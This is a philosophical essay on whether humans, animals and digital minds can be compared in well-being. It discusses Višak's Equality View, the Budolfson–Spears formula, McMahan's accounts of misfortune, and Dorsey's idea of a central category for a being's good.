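Višak accepts that humans, dogs and mice differ in cognitive and emotional capacities, but denies that these differences give them different capacities for well-being. She calls this position the *Equality View*. On the *Difference View*, which seems to be more common among philosophers, these differences do give them different capacities for well-being, so a barely happy human could be much better off than the happiest pig. On the Equality View, the human is probably worse off, since she may have many unmet needs while the pig has none.

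Shelly Kagan defends the Difference View with an objective list of goods. He thinks people have goods that other animals lack or have only in lesser forms, such as friendships based on mutual understanding, scientific knowledge, achievements and virtue. Kagan answers the suspicion that a squirrel would rank squirrel lives highest by saying that any animal able to consider the question would also count as a person. Višak accepts this reply but doubts that the goods on his list are good in themselves. A hedonist would value them only for the enjoyment they bring. According to Faria, Višak also asks why a solitary animal should be worse off than a social one because it has no relationships. Much of the disagreement is about whether goods an animal can't have should count against its well-being or be left out of the calculation.

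Both views assume that lives of different kinds are comparable, and Višak says she takes this for granted. She points out that laypeople and experts compare species without hesitation, laws on animal experiments require such comparisons, and many moral theories need them. None of this shows that there is a common standard in addition to each kind's own.

### Three arguments for equality

One of Višak's arguments uses Haybron's theory that well-being consists in self-fulfilment. Haybron's fuller account of self-fulfilment includes emotional flourishing, success in projects tied to one's identity and, more tentatively, health, vitality and bodily pleasure. In *The Applicability of the Self-Fulfillment Account of Welfare to Nonhuman Animals*, Višak and Balcombe (2013) consider how much of this applies to other animals. Individual sticklebacks are consistently bold or shy, so they have something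 like a temperament. Some birds help at another pair's nest, which gives them a social role. A newborn baby, however, has no moral character to fulfil. Višak and Balcombe suggest leaving out any part of the self that doesn't apply to the individual. In *Cross-Species Comparisons of Welfare*, Višak (2017) concludes that a squirrel and a human are equally well off if each is doing as well as it possibly can.

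If we leave out the parts of the self that don't apply to a kind, whether full flourishing puts every kind at the same level depends on how we combine the scores for the remaining parts. Suppose four parts apply to the human and two to the squirrel, and each part scores 1 when completely fulfilled. If we average the scores, both get 1. If we add them, the human gets 4 and the squirrel gets 2.

Višak also appeals to animal welfare science. Mark Bracke compared farm animals by scoring how far they could satisfy each of their needs, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Hens in battery cages scored 4 for food and water but only 2 for rest, because they had a wire floor and no perch. Across all the needs he scored, dairy cows at pasture averaged 3.19 and the hens 2.16, so Bracke concluded that the cows were better off. Because every species can reach the same top score, Višak takes this method to imply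 that all species have equal capacities for welfare.

But the top score of 4 is part of Bracke's method, not a finding about cows and hens. Višak acknowledges that welfare scientists take no explicit position on whether species differ in capacity. Their scores might show only how an animal is doing relative to its own potential, which a supporter of the Difference View can accept. The Five Freedoms, a widely used framework that covers hunger, distress, discomfort, pain and normal behaviour, also has a problem. As Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, an animal gets the best score if nothing is wrong, even if it could be doing far better. So two animals with perfect scores may not be flourishing equally, or at all.

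The third argument is that pleasure has the same function in every species, so the capacity for it is probably the same too. Višak thinks pleasure evolved to help animals choose beneficial actions, and that it is short-lived and relative to the options an animal has. Faria objects that species differ in their senses, nervous systems and emotional lives, so we shouldn't expect pleasures and pains to be equally intense in all of them. Sensitivity to pain varies a good deal even among humans. Greater cognitive complexity may intensify some experiences and dull others, while greater emotional complexity seems to widen their range.

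The evidence supports Višak's view more strongly for some animals than for others. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* finds more reason to think that humans and other mammals have roughly the same range of intensity than that humans have a much wider one. How mammals compare with other animals is unclear.

We can't tell from the function of pleasure whether full flourishing puts every kind at the same level. If a sheepdog gets 2 units of pleasure from stew and 1 from a nap, it chooses the stew, and it would make the same choice if the numbers were 200 and 100. Pleasures must differ in strength to guide choices, but that doesn't determine how strong they are overall. An argument from pleasure's evolved function also doesn't cover a digital mind, since natural selection did not shape its pleasures.

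### Shorter lives

Višak's claim of equality applies only to well-being at a given moment. For whole lives, she accepts the *total-duration view*, on which a longer life gives a being a greater capacity for well-being. If a cat and a human both score 0.8 throughout their lives, but the cat lives for 15 years and the human for 80, the cat's total is 12 and the human's is 64, so the cat is much worse off over its lifetime.

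We could avoid this result by dividing each total by the species' natural lifespan, which would give the cat and the human 0.8 each. In a blog post about page 99 of her book *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, Višak (2023) admits that this should appeal to people who, like her, hold the Equality View, because that view "itself can be seen as a relativizing view". She still thinks the total-duration view has more in its favour.

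She applies it to an imaginary kind of farming described by McMahan, in which scientists engineer animals to die in good health at the age when farmers would otherwise slaughter them. McMahan felt that this would be no improvement, but found it hard to say what would be wrong with it. If we divided by natural lifespan, a pig engineered to live for six happy months would have as good a life as a pig that lived happily for ten years. That is hard to accept, which counts in favour of using total duration.

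A similar case is a problem for the Equality View. Suppose the scientists leave the pig's lifespan alone but remove its interest in company, exploration and play, so that it is perfectly content in a bare stall. On that view, it can be as well off at any moment as an ordinary pig in a wood. But if a pig can lose out because its nature allows it fewer years, it seems it could also lose out because its nature allows it less in each year. Višak could reply that extra years add well-being, whereas extra powers only change its source, but someone who holds the Difference View will say that extra powers can add well-being too.

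Faria raises the problem that if cats are worse off than humans, people who give priority to the worst off may have to move resources from humans to cats. Višak answers that giving cats priority would do no good, because nobody can prolong their natural life expectancy. Faria replies that somebody might one day be able to, and cites Peter Vallentyne's argument that we might then have to enhance the animals with less capacity for well-being. She also finds that the Equality View offers little practical guidance, for example on whether to prolong a human's life or an animal's. Višak concedes that the view is compatible with favouring the human. The lack of guidance is less of a weakness than it seems, because a theory about how well off different beings can be need not determine whom to save.

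### Multiplying position by potential

In *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, Budolfson and Spears agree with Višak that welfare scientists can estimate how well an animal is doing relative to its potential, but they treat this as one of three factors. For an average member of a species *s*, they propose

*u*ₛ = πₛ × δₛ × *f*ₛ

where *u*ₛ is lifetime well-being, πₛ is the species' capacity for well-being per unit of time relative to a human's, δₛ is the length of the life, and *f*ₛ is how well the animal is flourishing relative to the capacity of its species.

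Budolfson and Spears credit Kevin Wong's 2016 Princeton undergraduate thesis with identifying π as the main unknown. According to Višak, Wong distinguished "experiential" from "absolute" welfare to capture differences in capacity between species. Experiential welfare probably corresponds most closely to *f* in the formula, on which a mouse and a human can score equally, and absolute welfare to π × *f*, on which they may not. If we set π at 1 for every species, the formula gives the Equality View combined with total duration, so the two sides disagree only about π.

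To estimate π, Budolfson and Spears raise a measurable feature of a species to a power ψ and divide by the result for humans. They illustrate this with neuron counts, which they put at 86 billion for a human and 250 million for an average wild mammal. If ψ is 1, π for the mammal is about 0.0029, and one human year is worth 344 mammal years. If ψ is 2, one human year is worth almost 120,000 mammal years. They don't consider setting ψ to 0, which would make π equal to 1 for every species, as the Equality View requires.

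In the earlier example, the sheepdog had a proportional score of 0.90 and the woman had a score of 0.54. Suppose that the dog lives for 12 years and the woman for 80, that their scores never change, and that the figure for wild mammals applies to dogs.

| | π for the dog | Dog, one year | Woman, one year | Dog, whole life | Woman, whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality View | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 10.8 | 43.2 |
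| Formula, ψ = 1 | 0.0029 | 0.0026 | 0.54 | 0.031 | 43.2 |
| Formula, ψ = 2 | 0.0000085 | 0.0000076 | 0.54 | 0.000091 | 43.2 |

On the Equality View, the dog is better off than the woman in any given year, but not over a lifetime. With either value of ψ, the woman is much better off both in any given year and over a lifetime. The dog remains better off in a given year only if π is above 0.6, which would require ψ to be below about 0.09.

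The choice also matters for policy. Budolfson and colleagues imagine that a larger cage improves a year of a hen's life by a quarter of the distance from 0 to full welfare. Using forebrain neurons, they put the hen's potential at 0.0029, so its gain equals about 0.0007 of a healthy human year. If a healthy human year is worth $580,000, the larger cage is worth $420.50 per hen. The Equality View implies that the hen's potential is 1, which would make the cage worth $145,000 per hen.

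Neuron counts are a crude measure, as Budolfson and Spears acknowledge. Suffering also poses a difficulty, because π shrinks bad states as well as good ones. If the worst state a dog can be in is −1 on its own scale and π is 0.0029, its well-being in that state is −0.0029. A human at −0.01, whose life is only just worse than no life, would then be worse off than a dog in the worst agony it could feel. This is very hard to believe and suggests that π is much higher for mammals than neuron counts imply. Researchers who estimate welfare ranges use many more features than the number of neurons.

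Better estimates would not answer the argument for incomparability. The value π is the rate for converting dog scores into human ones, and Budolfson and Spears acknowledge that the formula does not help us find it. If the standards for dogs and humans are unconnected, there is no correct rate to estimate.

### Trivial natures and half-used powers

An Aristotelian who wants full flourishing to be equal across kinds will probably measure a being's well-being as a share of its potential. This works fairly well for mice and humans but gives strange results for simpler beings.

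A digital mind might have only one power, noticing with mild contentment that a lamp is on. If the lamp is always on, the mind uses all of its potential, so on this measure it scores 1 and is better off than the woman and nearly everyone else. On the earlier figures, McTaggart's oyster needed more than 85,000 years to overtake a human who lived for 85. If the oyster is fully flourishing as an oyster, each of its years now also counts as 1, and it overtakes the human in its 86th year.

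Višak could say that the lamp-watcher lacks nothing it could miss. That is a good reply about a mouse and perhaps a fair one about the lamp-watcher, but never missing anything is not obviously the same as being well off. She and Balcombe also suggest that when we doubt whether any part of the self applies to a being, we usually doubt whether it has well-being at all. The lamp-watcher might then have no well-being. But if we made its mind slightly more complex, until it definitely had well-being, its capacity for well-being would jump from nothing to the same as a human's.

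If the lamp-watcher gains the power to enjoy music and uses half of it, its score falls from 1 to 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. This happens even though it is as contented with the lamp as before, never suffers, and now enjoys some music as well. In general, if a being has *k* equally weighted powers and uses, on average, a share *s* of each, then a new power of which it uses a share *q* changes its score to (*ks* + *q*)/(*k* + 1), which is lower than *s* whenever *q* is less than *s*. Giving the new power less weight makes the fall smaller but doesn't prevent it.

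The same arithmetic can make a loss look like a benefit. The woman's lowest share was 0.30, for her social powers. If a drug destroyed those powers and left the others unchanged, her average would rise from 0.54 to 0.60. Višak and Balcombe accept that losing the potential for some part of self-fulfilment is not in itself a harm, if the individual survives the change. Averaging has the stronger implication that the drug makes her better off. In practice she might grieve for her friendships or lose projects that depended on them, but these would be side effects, and a thorough enough drug could remove the grief too.

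One response is to measure the woman against the potential of human beings in general, so that she can't raise her score by losing a power that humans normally have. The drug would then lower her score, but the lamp-watcher would still score 1 if it were typical of its kind.

Višak doesn't need proportional scores, because the Equality View is a claim about the highest level each being can reach. A hedonist could accept it while measuring only how pleasant each life is. A half-used capacity for music would then add some pleasure and take nothing away. But it would be an empirical question whether the mouse, the human and the lamp-watcher can all reach the same peak of pleasure. The fact that each can live well as the kind of thing it is would give us no reason to expect that they can.

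### Cheap natures

Proportional scores can't exceed 1, so at any given moment the best-off digital mind possible would be less than twice as well off as the woman at 0.54. This cap doesn't rule out super-beneficiaries, because Shulman and Bostrom define them by how efficiently they turn resources into well-being. Višak doesn't claim this, but it can be inferred from the view. A mind with a modest nature could reach 1 with very few resources, and the lamp-watcher needs only a little computing power and a light bulb. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, digital minds get 120 times as much life as a human from the same energy. If those minds all score 1, they get about 222 times as much well-being from the energy as the woman does.

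Such minds would differ from Nozick's utility monster, which keeps gaining from every sacrifice. Once the lamp-watcher has its bulb, more electricity does not increase its well-being at that moment. Creating more well-being would require building more lamp-watchers or running the existing ones for longer. On the total-duration view, a single lamp-watcher could accumulate well-being over time without limit. One that ran for 80,000 years would have 1,000 times the lifetime well-being of a human who flourished fully for 80.

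## Misfortune, species norms and beings with unusual capacities

The lamp-watcher realises all of its potential but still seems to get very little out of life. McMahan's work offers a way to accept both judgments. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), he observes that a dog has a relatively low level of well-being, and that a normal human adult at the same level would be very badly off. Yet the dog may be flourishing, because its life is a good one for a dog.

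McMahan uses the word *fortune* for how a being's level of well-being compares with the standard proper to it. He admits that the word isn't quite right, since a misfortune is usually an event, such as a fire, and he means a lasting condition. He also calls fortunate beings "well off", but here "better off" still means "having more well-being". Few people think being an animal is a misfortune. McMahan mentions a possible exception in McTaggart, who is said to have left his cat asleep in his favourite armchair because he pitied it for not being a person.

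The distinction between fortune and well-being threatens the first premise of the argument for incomparability, that how well a being is doing depends only on how far it meets the standard for its kind. If "doing well" means being fortunate, the premise may be true. But the conclusion is about well-being, and levels of well-being might still be comparable, like the weights of the mouse and the elephant. The sheepdog could be more fortunate than the woman and yet have less well-being.

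This doesn't prove that levels are comparable, because calling the dog's level "relatively low" already puts dogs and humans on one scale. McMahan defends the scale in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* (2009) by appealing, like Kagan, to goods such as knowledge, achievement and deep friendship, which he thinks other animals cannot have. In his view, even a barely contented human who has some of these goods is much better off than any animal. He adds that most of us would not exchange a fixed number of years of ordinary life for any number of contented years without the capacities these goods require.

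McMahan acknowledges that a narrow hedonist would disagree, and Korsgaard would too. The people making his imaginary exchange also have human tastes, as Mill's judges did. So the argument for incomparability survives, but with less support. The fact that a contented dog is flourishing no longer shows that *well-being* is relative to kind, because McMahan can explain the same fact in terms of fortune.

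### Measuring a being against its species

McMahan introduced fortune to help answer whether justice requires society to give special compensation to people born with the most profound intellectual disabilities, whose psychological capacities he compares with those of other animals. He apologises to their families and says that his claims don't apply to people with mild or moderate disabilities. The comparison is controversial. McMahan quotes the philosopher Eva Kittay, who writes that she does not know what it means for a human to have the cognition of another animal.

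Most people believe that someone with such a disability is unfortunate and that a dog with similar capacities is not. A standard based on species seems to explain why. McMahan considers one such standard, the *Species Norm Account*, on which a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below the higher levels that the capacities normal for its species make possible. This is better than comparing a being's well-being with what is typical of its species. By that standard, almost nobody would have been unfortunate in a period when almost every human life was short and miserable.

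One of McMahan's counterexamples is an infant with anencephaly, who is born without cerebral hemispheres and can't be conscious. No human being falls further short of the norm, so the account seems to imply that this infant is the most unfortunate human being. McMahan thinks it makes no more sense to call the infant unfortunate than to call a plant unfortunate. Defenders can avoid this problem by applying the account only to beings capable of well-being.

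The Superchimp is a harder case for the Species Norm Account. In this thought experiment, scientists engineer a chimpanzee with the cognitive and emotional capacities of a ten-year-old child. After using these capacities for some years, it suffers brain damage that leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. It then lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. The Species Norm Account implies that it is now no more unfortunate than they are. McMahan finds this clearly wrong, because we would think a child who had lost the same capacities was in a terrible state.

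Next, he supposes that chimpanzees can inherit the enhancement, and that the enhanced animals breed until they outnumber the rest. The ordinary chimpanzees live exactly as before, but the norm for their species has risen, so on this account they have become unfortunate. Calling the enhanced animals a new species doesn't avoid this result. If a large inherited improvement creates a new species, an equally large inherited impairment should too, and some people with profound disabilities would no longer count as human.

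McMahan later added an objection from human evolution. If the norm covers the whole history of the species, it rises as later generations become more intelligent. Our remote ancestors therefore become more and more unfortunate long after their deaths, although nothing about their well-being has changed. The account also implies that healthy babies are unfortunate, because they are far below the adult norm. We could use a separate norm for each age, but then we could no longer call mental decline in extreme old age a misfortune, because it is normal at that age.

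### Measuring a being against itself

Perhaps people with profound disabilities are unfortunate because they themselves could have had greater capacities. On the *Individual Possibility Account*, a being's fortune depends on how its well-being compares with the range it could have had if born with the best capacities possible for it. Dogs are not unfortunate, since no dog could have been born with capacities much greater than a normal dog's.

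McMahan rejects this account because of what it implies about identity. Some disabilities result from an accident early in development, and the same person might have existed without them. Others result from genes, and sometimes different genes would have produced a different person. The account would then treat one of two people with very similar disabilities as unfortunate and the other as not. If we reply that genetic enhancement could have given either of them normal capacities without changing who they were, then it could presumably have given a dog those capacities too, and made the rest of us far more intelligent. Every dog and every human would then be unfortunate.

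McMahan then compares three people who all have about the same well-being as a contented dog. Strokes have reduced the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a dull, stolid man to this level. The third person was born with a profound intellectual disability and has always been at this level. All three belong to the same species, so the Species Norm Account treats them as equally unfortunate. McMahan thinks that Russell is the most unfortunate and the person born with the disability the least, because Russell has fallen furthest.

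The *Peak Capacity Account* gives this result by comparing a being's well-being with the levels open to it when its capacities were at their highest. It also gives the answer McMahan wants about the Superchimp. But on this account, an infant who suffers brain damage that stops all further mental development need not be unfortunate, even as an adult, because it never had greater capacities.

McMahan's preferred view, the *Native Potential Account*, uses the highest capacities that a being has actually had or natively had the potential to develop. He describes it as more plausible than its rivals but states four objections and admits that he can't answer them all.

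The account implies that the infant with brain damage is unfortunate but that one born with an equally severe disability is not, even though neither will ever develop further. McMahan replies that if doctors could help only one of them, it would seem more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other infant's brain. This reply won't convince people who don't share that intuition.

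If the infant with brain damage could have grown up to be as brilliant as Russell, the account implies that the two are equally unfortunate. But it seems worse to lose capacities than to lose the chance to develop them. McMahan would therefore give more weight to lost capacities, though he doesn't say how much more. Healthy babies also have a great deal of unrealised potential, but McMahan answers that they have not *failed* to realise it, because the time for doing so has not yet come.

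McMahan says he can't draw a principled line around what counts as native potential, which leaves one objection to his view unanswered. Needing outside help can't disqualify a potential, since a child needs care and education to develop. If eye transplants were routine, we would readily say that someone born with defective eyes had the potential to see. Chemicals that make up for a deficiency in the brain also seem to bring out a potential that was already there. But if a potential that depends on grafting in new brain tissue counts too, and the technique would work on dogs, then dogs have the potential for much greater capacities and are unfortunate after all.

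Even if he could, the account would conflict with common sense, because it implies that a person born with a profound disability may not be unfortunate. McMahan accepts this. He thinks we rank beings as higher or lower by their psychological capacities, and that it is not a misfortune to be a lower being.

The Superchimp also creates a problem for the argument for incomparability, although McMahan doesn't use it this way. Someone who accepts the argument must say which standard applies to the animal. If it is always the standard for chimpanzees, the brain damage took away nothing that the standard requires. If the enhancement gave the animal a new standard and the damage restored the old one, its lives before and after the damage fall under different standards, so neither is better or worse than the other. Either way, we can't say that the damage left the Superchimp worse off, though it seems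 plain that it did.

A defender could say that the higher standard, once acquired, applies for the rest of the animal's life, which would let us say that the animal is worse off after the damage. But then its standard depends on its history, and another chimpanzee with exactly the same mind but a different history would have a different standard.

### In defence of species norms

The Species Norm Account agrees with common sense about people born with profound disabilities, and some philosophers think this is a good reason to keep it. Martha Nussbaum, who extended her theory of justice to other animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023), is the best-known of them. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, quotes an earlier essay in which she writes that the life of a child with a severe mental disability is tragic in a way that a chimpanzee's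 life is not. She holds that the "species norm (duly evaluated)" is the benchmark for whether a creature has decent opportunities to flourish.

The words in brackets matter because humans characteristically have some bad traits, and nobody thinks a person is unfortunate to lack them. Someone therefore has to select the characteristics that belong in the norm. McMahan argues that a norm selected in this way begs the question, because it already assumes that lacking certain capacities is a misfortune. The objection is less damaging to Nussbaum, who is open about evaluating characteristics, than to someone who hopes to derive the norm from biology. But she still needs a reason for the selection that doesn't depend on our prior belief that the child is unfortunate.

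Grau finds McMahan's counterexamples much weaker than McMahan does. He doesn't think it arbitrary to say that the child who loses these capacities is deprived in a way that the Superchimp is not. He also points out that falling short of a species norm could be one way of being unfortunate among others. On his hybrid view, the Superchimp is deprived relative to its own potential but not relative to its species, while a human with the same loss is deprived in both respects. Grau is inclined to think that the two deprivations add up.

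He also sees nothing absurd in a rising norm. If humans became far more intelligent and a child were then born with what is now normal intelligence, he thinks we could reasonably call the child tragically deprived. In his view, we would resist saying this only if we had come to think of the more intelligent humans as a different kind, such as "Superhumans".

McMahan discusses a similar case and gives a different explanation. If everyone else became much more intelligent overnight, you would be unfortunate, partly because you would probably be lonely and unable to compete. You would also measure yourself against them because you identify with them. But if you lived in an isolated colony on a distant planet, and only the people on Earth had changed, you would hardly feel unfortunate. Chimpanzees don't identify with a group in this way, so McMahan thinks the comparison with Superchimps does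 them no harm.

Grau's best argument is about consistency. By the time of *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan allowed that our judgments of fortune may involve comparing someone with other members of their nation, social class or peer group, and with persons in general. Grau asks why the human species should be the one group we may not use for comparison. If the rise of the Superchimps refutes species norms, a general rise in the intelligence of persons should equally refute comparisons with other persons.

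McMahan could answer that comparisons with a group matter only to those who identify with it, so they would not matter to chimpanzees or to people with the most profound disabilities. But Grau is describing how *we* regard a person with such a disability, as someone who has a human life to lead and has missed much of what it usually contains. Grau seems right that this is a recognisable form of deprivation. However, it is a judgment about fortune, and someone can accept it while ranking the well-being of humans and chimpanzees on a single scale.

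### Equality between humans and mice

If nearly all mice are worse off than nearly all humans, people who believe in equality face the problem that Faria raised about cats, which Peter Vallentyne had discussed in *Of Mice and Men* (2005). *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?* on the Practical Ethics blog explains that Vallentyne called it the "Problematic Conclusion" that equality requires us to transfer a great many resources from humans to other animals. He suggested equalising fortune, measured relative to a being's cognitive capacities, instead of well-being.

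Suppose a woman has a well-being of 60 out of a possible 100, while a mouse has 6 out of a possible 10. The mouse is 54 units behind, and we could not bring it close to her level within the limits of its nature. But each has 60% of the well-being it could have, so if we care about equal fortune, there is no inequality to correct. If the woman falls to 40, then on this view we should help her before the mouse, although she still has far more well-being.

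McMahan also finds equality of fortune plausible across groups with different capacities. He thinks it would require little of us toward animals, mainly that we leave them alone. That may be too optimistic, since many wild animals probably do badly even relative to what is possible for them.

Fortune can't replace well-being for every purpose. One extra unit of well-being raises the mouse's fortune by 0.1 and the woman's by only 0.01, so anyone who wanted to maximise total fortune would have to value a unit for the mouse ten times as highly. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, gives a more extreme example, in which saving a bee's life and sparing a person a headache are equally large benefits in absolute terms. Relative to how much well-being each could have, the bee's benefit is enormous and the person's is tiny. If only relative size mattered, we might have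 to save one bee rather than spare the whole human population a headache. Lohmar proposes that a benefit can be important enough to count if it is large in either absolute or relative terms.

Practical Ethics raises a different objection to Vallentyne's solution. If animals have a weaker claim to resources because of their limited capacities, then so do people with profound intellectual disabilities. Many people who would gladly accept the result for mice would find it appalling in this case.

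Kagan uses a version of the problem to argue that animals have a lower moral status than we do. If their status were equal to ours, he says, we might have to put out expensive cheeses for mice and carrots for rabbits, which he finds absurd. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, replies that this doesn't follow, because we may be able to do much more good for a human with the same effort. He also describes a world where elves live many times longer than humans but have similar minds, and so similar moral status on Kagan's view. Few readers of fantasy think that such a society should heavily favour its humans to make up for their shorter lives. Crummett suggests that we tend to discount inequalities that arise from nature rather than from anyone's actions. If that tendency is justified, the gap between humans and mice need not trouble an egalitarian, whatever the moral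 status of mice. If it isn't, we should be less confident that a duty to provide for mice and rabbits would be absurd.

Others accept the conclusion. Horta (2016) argues in *Egalitarianism and Animals* that egalitarians should give priority to animals because they are worse off than humans.

All these writers assume that we can compare the well-being of humans and mice. In *Distributive Justice and Animal Welfare* (2021), Morreale treats the lack of a common measure and the problematic conclusion as closely related obstacles to including animals in theories of justice. But the first obstacle would remove the second, because without a common measure no mouse would be worse off than any human, and there would be no inequality of well-being between them. The drawback is that an egalitarian could no longer say that a dog in agony is worse off than a contented human.

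### A digital mind cut back to an earlier version

Suppose a company creates a digital mind that could reach a well-being of 400. After a year, the company cuts its abilities back to those of an earlier version, which can reach only 100. The mind doesn't miss what it has lost, and its well-being is now 90. A second mind has run as the earlier version from the start and is also at 90. The woman who lost her job could reach 100 and is at 54. We are assuming, as McMahan does, that all three are on one scale. We also have to assume that the first mind survives the change and isn't replaced by another mind.

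| Account | Is the cut-back mind unfortunate? | Is the mind that was always the earlier version unfortunate? |
|---|---|---|
| Species Norm | Only if the full version sets the norm for its kind | Only if the full version sets the norm for its kind |
| Individual Possibility | Yes | Yes, if the company could have created the same mind with greater abilities |
| Peak Capacity | Yes | No |
| Native Potential | Yes | No, unless the possibility of an upgrade counts as native potential |

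The Species Norm Account can't distinguish between the two minds if they belong to the same kind. We can't apply it to either of them until we know what that kind is, which is much less clear than it was for the Superchimp. If the company's newest model sets the norm, releasing a better one could make every older mind unfortunate, as the spread of Superchimps did to ordinary chimpanzees.

On the other three accounts, the cut-back mind is unfortunate because it once had greater abilities. Its well-being is 90 when it could have been 400, a share of 0.225. The second mind has the same experiences and level of well-being, but its share on the Peak Capacity Account is 0.9. People who think that only a mind's present condition can matter to it will find this hard to accept. McMahan would presumably compare the cut-back mind to Russell after his stroke and the second mind to a contented dog.

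Grau's hybrid view also implies that the cut-back mind is unfortunate relative to its own potential, and more unfortunate if the full version is the norm for its kind.

The difficulty about native potential is worse for digital minds than for animals. Upgrading the second mind might take only more memory and a new set of files. The upgrade could be like an eye transplant, which brings out a potential that is already there, or like a graft of new brain tissue, which may not. If every possible upgrade counts towards a mind's native potential, nearly all digital minds will be unfortunate, however well their lives are going.

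None of these accounts implies that the cut-back mind is worse off than the woman. On the assumed numbers it is better off, at 90 to her 54, but less fortunate, with a share of 0.225 to her 0.54. If the earlier version could reach only 30 and the mind were now at 27, it would be worse off than her but more fortunate, with a share of 0.9. The accounts of fortune take these levels as given, so none of them provides a common scale for someone who doubts that a digital mind and a human can share one.

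## Which kind sets the standard, and what kind a digital mind is

We couldn't reach a clear verdict on the cut-back digital mind under the Species Norm Account because we didn't know its kind. Even humans and dogs, whose kinds seem clearer, belong to many kinds at once. The woman who lost her job is a human being, a mammal, a mother, a reader and a citizen. If being well off means living well as the kind of thing one is, a theory has to specify which of these kinds sets the standard.

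The philosopher Dale Dorsey uses the term *central axiological category* for the category that matters most for a being's good. He starts from the formula that the good for an *x* is to flourish as an *x* by developing and exercising the capacities characteristic of *x*s with excellence. We can't use the formula to assess anyone's well-being until we replace *x* with a category, and each person belongs to several. Dorsey is a human being, a philosopher, an omnivore and a fan of the Kansas City Royals baseball team, and his well-being presumably doesn't consist in excellence as a fan. Aristotle, Hurka and most other perfectionists choose "human", which Dorsey thinks is arbitrary.

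### Neanderthals, nomads and Bertie Wooster

Dorsey imagines that the Neanderthals never died out. They can't interbreed with us, but they trade with us, learn from us and form lifelong friendships with us. Eventually both species live in one society, with no significant difference in intellect or language. If species is the central category, what is good for your Neanderthal neighbour is fundamentally different from what is good for you, which Dorsey finds absurd. Adding the argument for incomparability makes the result worse, because you would then be no better off than your neighbour even when the neighbour is in agony and you are perfectly well.

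He also asks why smaller groups shouldn't have their own standards if species do. Someone might say that the good of nomads consists in travel, distance and small mobile communities, while the good of settled people consists in security, permanent shelter and roots. Dorsey doesn't believe this, but he asks what makes the line between humans and other beings more important than the line between nomads and everyone else. One could reply that wandering and settling are two ways of living a human life. Dorsey agrees, but says this doesn't explain why a nomad's good is to live well as a human rather than as a nomad. Insisting that being human is more fundamental just repeats the claim.

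Aristotelians have a fairly good answer about the Neanderthals. Foot and Thompson don't use "life form" in a biologist's sense, so Aristotelians could say that two peoples who talk, work, reason and bring up children in the same ways share a life form. The standard would then depend on how beings live, not on their ancestry. A digital mind would no longer obviously fall outside that standard, although one that never eats, ages or has children probably would.

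Critics also object that human nature includes both too much and too little. Bernard Williams pointed out that humans light fires and have sex without regard to season, but it is hard to believe that exercising these capacities is good for everyone. Perfectionists can exclude them by narrowing their account of human nature. Dorsey challenges the narrower account with the example of Bertie Wooster, P. G. Wodehouse's idle hero, who spends a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon seems good for Bertie, though he exercises no capacity that the narrower account is likely to include. If perfectionists widen the account again to cover Bertie's afternoon, they may have to include lighting fires as well.

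### Rational agents and valuers

One alternative is to judge the woman as a rational agent. The philosopher David Brink, following T. H. Green, understands human nature as the power to step back from one's desires, ask what it would be best to do, and act on the answer. The category of rational agents includes the imaginary Neanderthals but excludes humans who lack that power. Dorsey thinks this category may improve on "human" but suits a different purpose. The power to deliberate explains why we can hold people responsible for what they do, but that is no reason to think it also determines what is good for them.

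In *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, Crane and Sandler (2017) hold that the right kind for judging someone's character is "human moral agent", not "human being", since an infant is human but neither virtuous nor vicious. They choose this kind because it picks out the individuals whom it makes sense to judge morally, and they note that artificially intelligent moral agents are also possible. If the purpose of a judgment helps to determine the kind, judgments of well-being need a kind suited to assessing well-being.

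Dorsey proposes the category of *valuer*. People value some things for their own benefit, such as a career or a fine meal, and other things for the sake of others or the world, such as the survival of the *Mona Lisa*. Dorsey bases well-being only on the things people value for their own benefit. A valuer flourishes to the extent that her values are coherent and appropriate (if there are facts about what is worth valuing) and what she values comes about. She can change her values, as Dorsey did when he gave up his plan to be a professional trombonist. She also doesn't have to bring these things about herself. If she is indifferent between going to a concert and having her husband put on a record of the same symphony, she does equally well either way. On this view, Bertie's afternoon is good for him because he values it, and lighting fires is good only for those who value doing so.

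Dorsey gives two reasons for thinking that this category isn't arbitrary. First, the attitudes that define a valuer already concern what she wants for her own sake, whereas the ability to deliberate need not. Second, he appeals to Peter Railton's claim that a conception of someone's good is "intolerably alienated" if that good might fail to engage her in any way. For example, a role in a community is hardly good for a person who loathes it, even if it suits her species well.

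The second reason supports Dorsey less than he needs, because Kraut's condition that something is good for a person only if she enjoys it also links her good to her attitudes, and someone who accepts it can keep "human" as the category. Dorsey's view also resembles a desire theory. He defends the resemblance and lists several differences, including that valuing something involves more than desiring it. Still, an Aristotelian may feel that the account now judges the woman by what she happens to care about rather than by her nature.

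The sheepdog needs a different category. Dorsey thinks that cats are not valuers and leaves open which category is central for them, suggesting "predator", "domestic animal" or "being who can feel pleasure". He thinks infants and people who can't form evaluative attitudes may need their own categories too. The standard that applies to someone could therefore change during their life. If a stroke destroyed the woman's ability to value anything, she would move to another category, and the argument for incomparability would imply that she was no worse off than before. The Superchimp case raised the same difficulty, but here it arises for an ordinary human being.

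### Several natures at once

We may not need to choose just one category. Prinzing's *Explanatory perfectionism* treats perfectionism as an explanation of the other theories of well-being, not as their competitor. If he asks why publishing a paper was good for him, "because it fulfilled your nature" is unhelpful. It is more natural to say that it pleased him, that he wanted it, or that it was an achievement. Perfectionism then explains why pleasure, satisfied desires or achievements are good for anyone. A hedonist can say that people are fundamentally subjects of experience, and that a subject of experience does well by having good experiences. A desire theorist can say that people are fundamentally desirers. On this reading, the dispute about well-being is partly about what people fundamentally are.

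Prinzing thinks we are several things at once. In his view, health is good for us because we are organisms, happiness because we are emotional beings, successfully pursuing our goals because we are rational agents, and close relationships because we are social beings. He doesn't find it very plausible that being a valuer is deeper than any of these.

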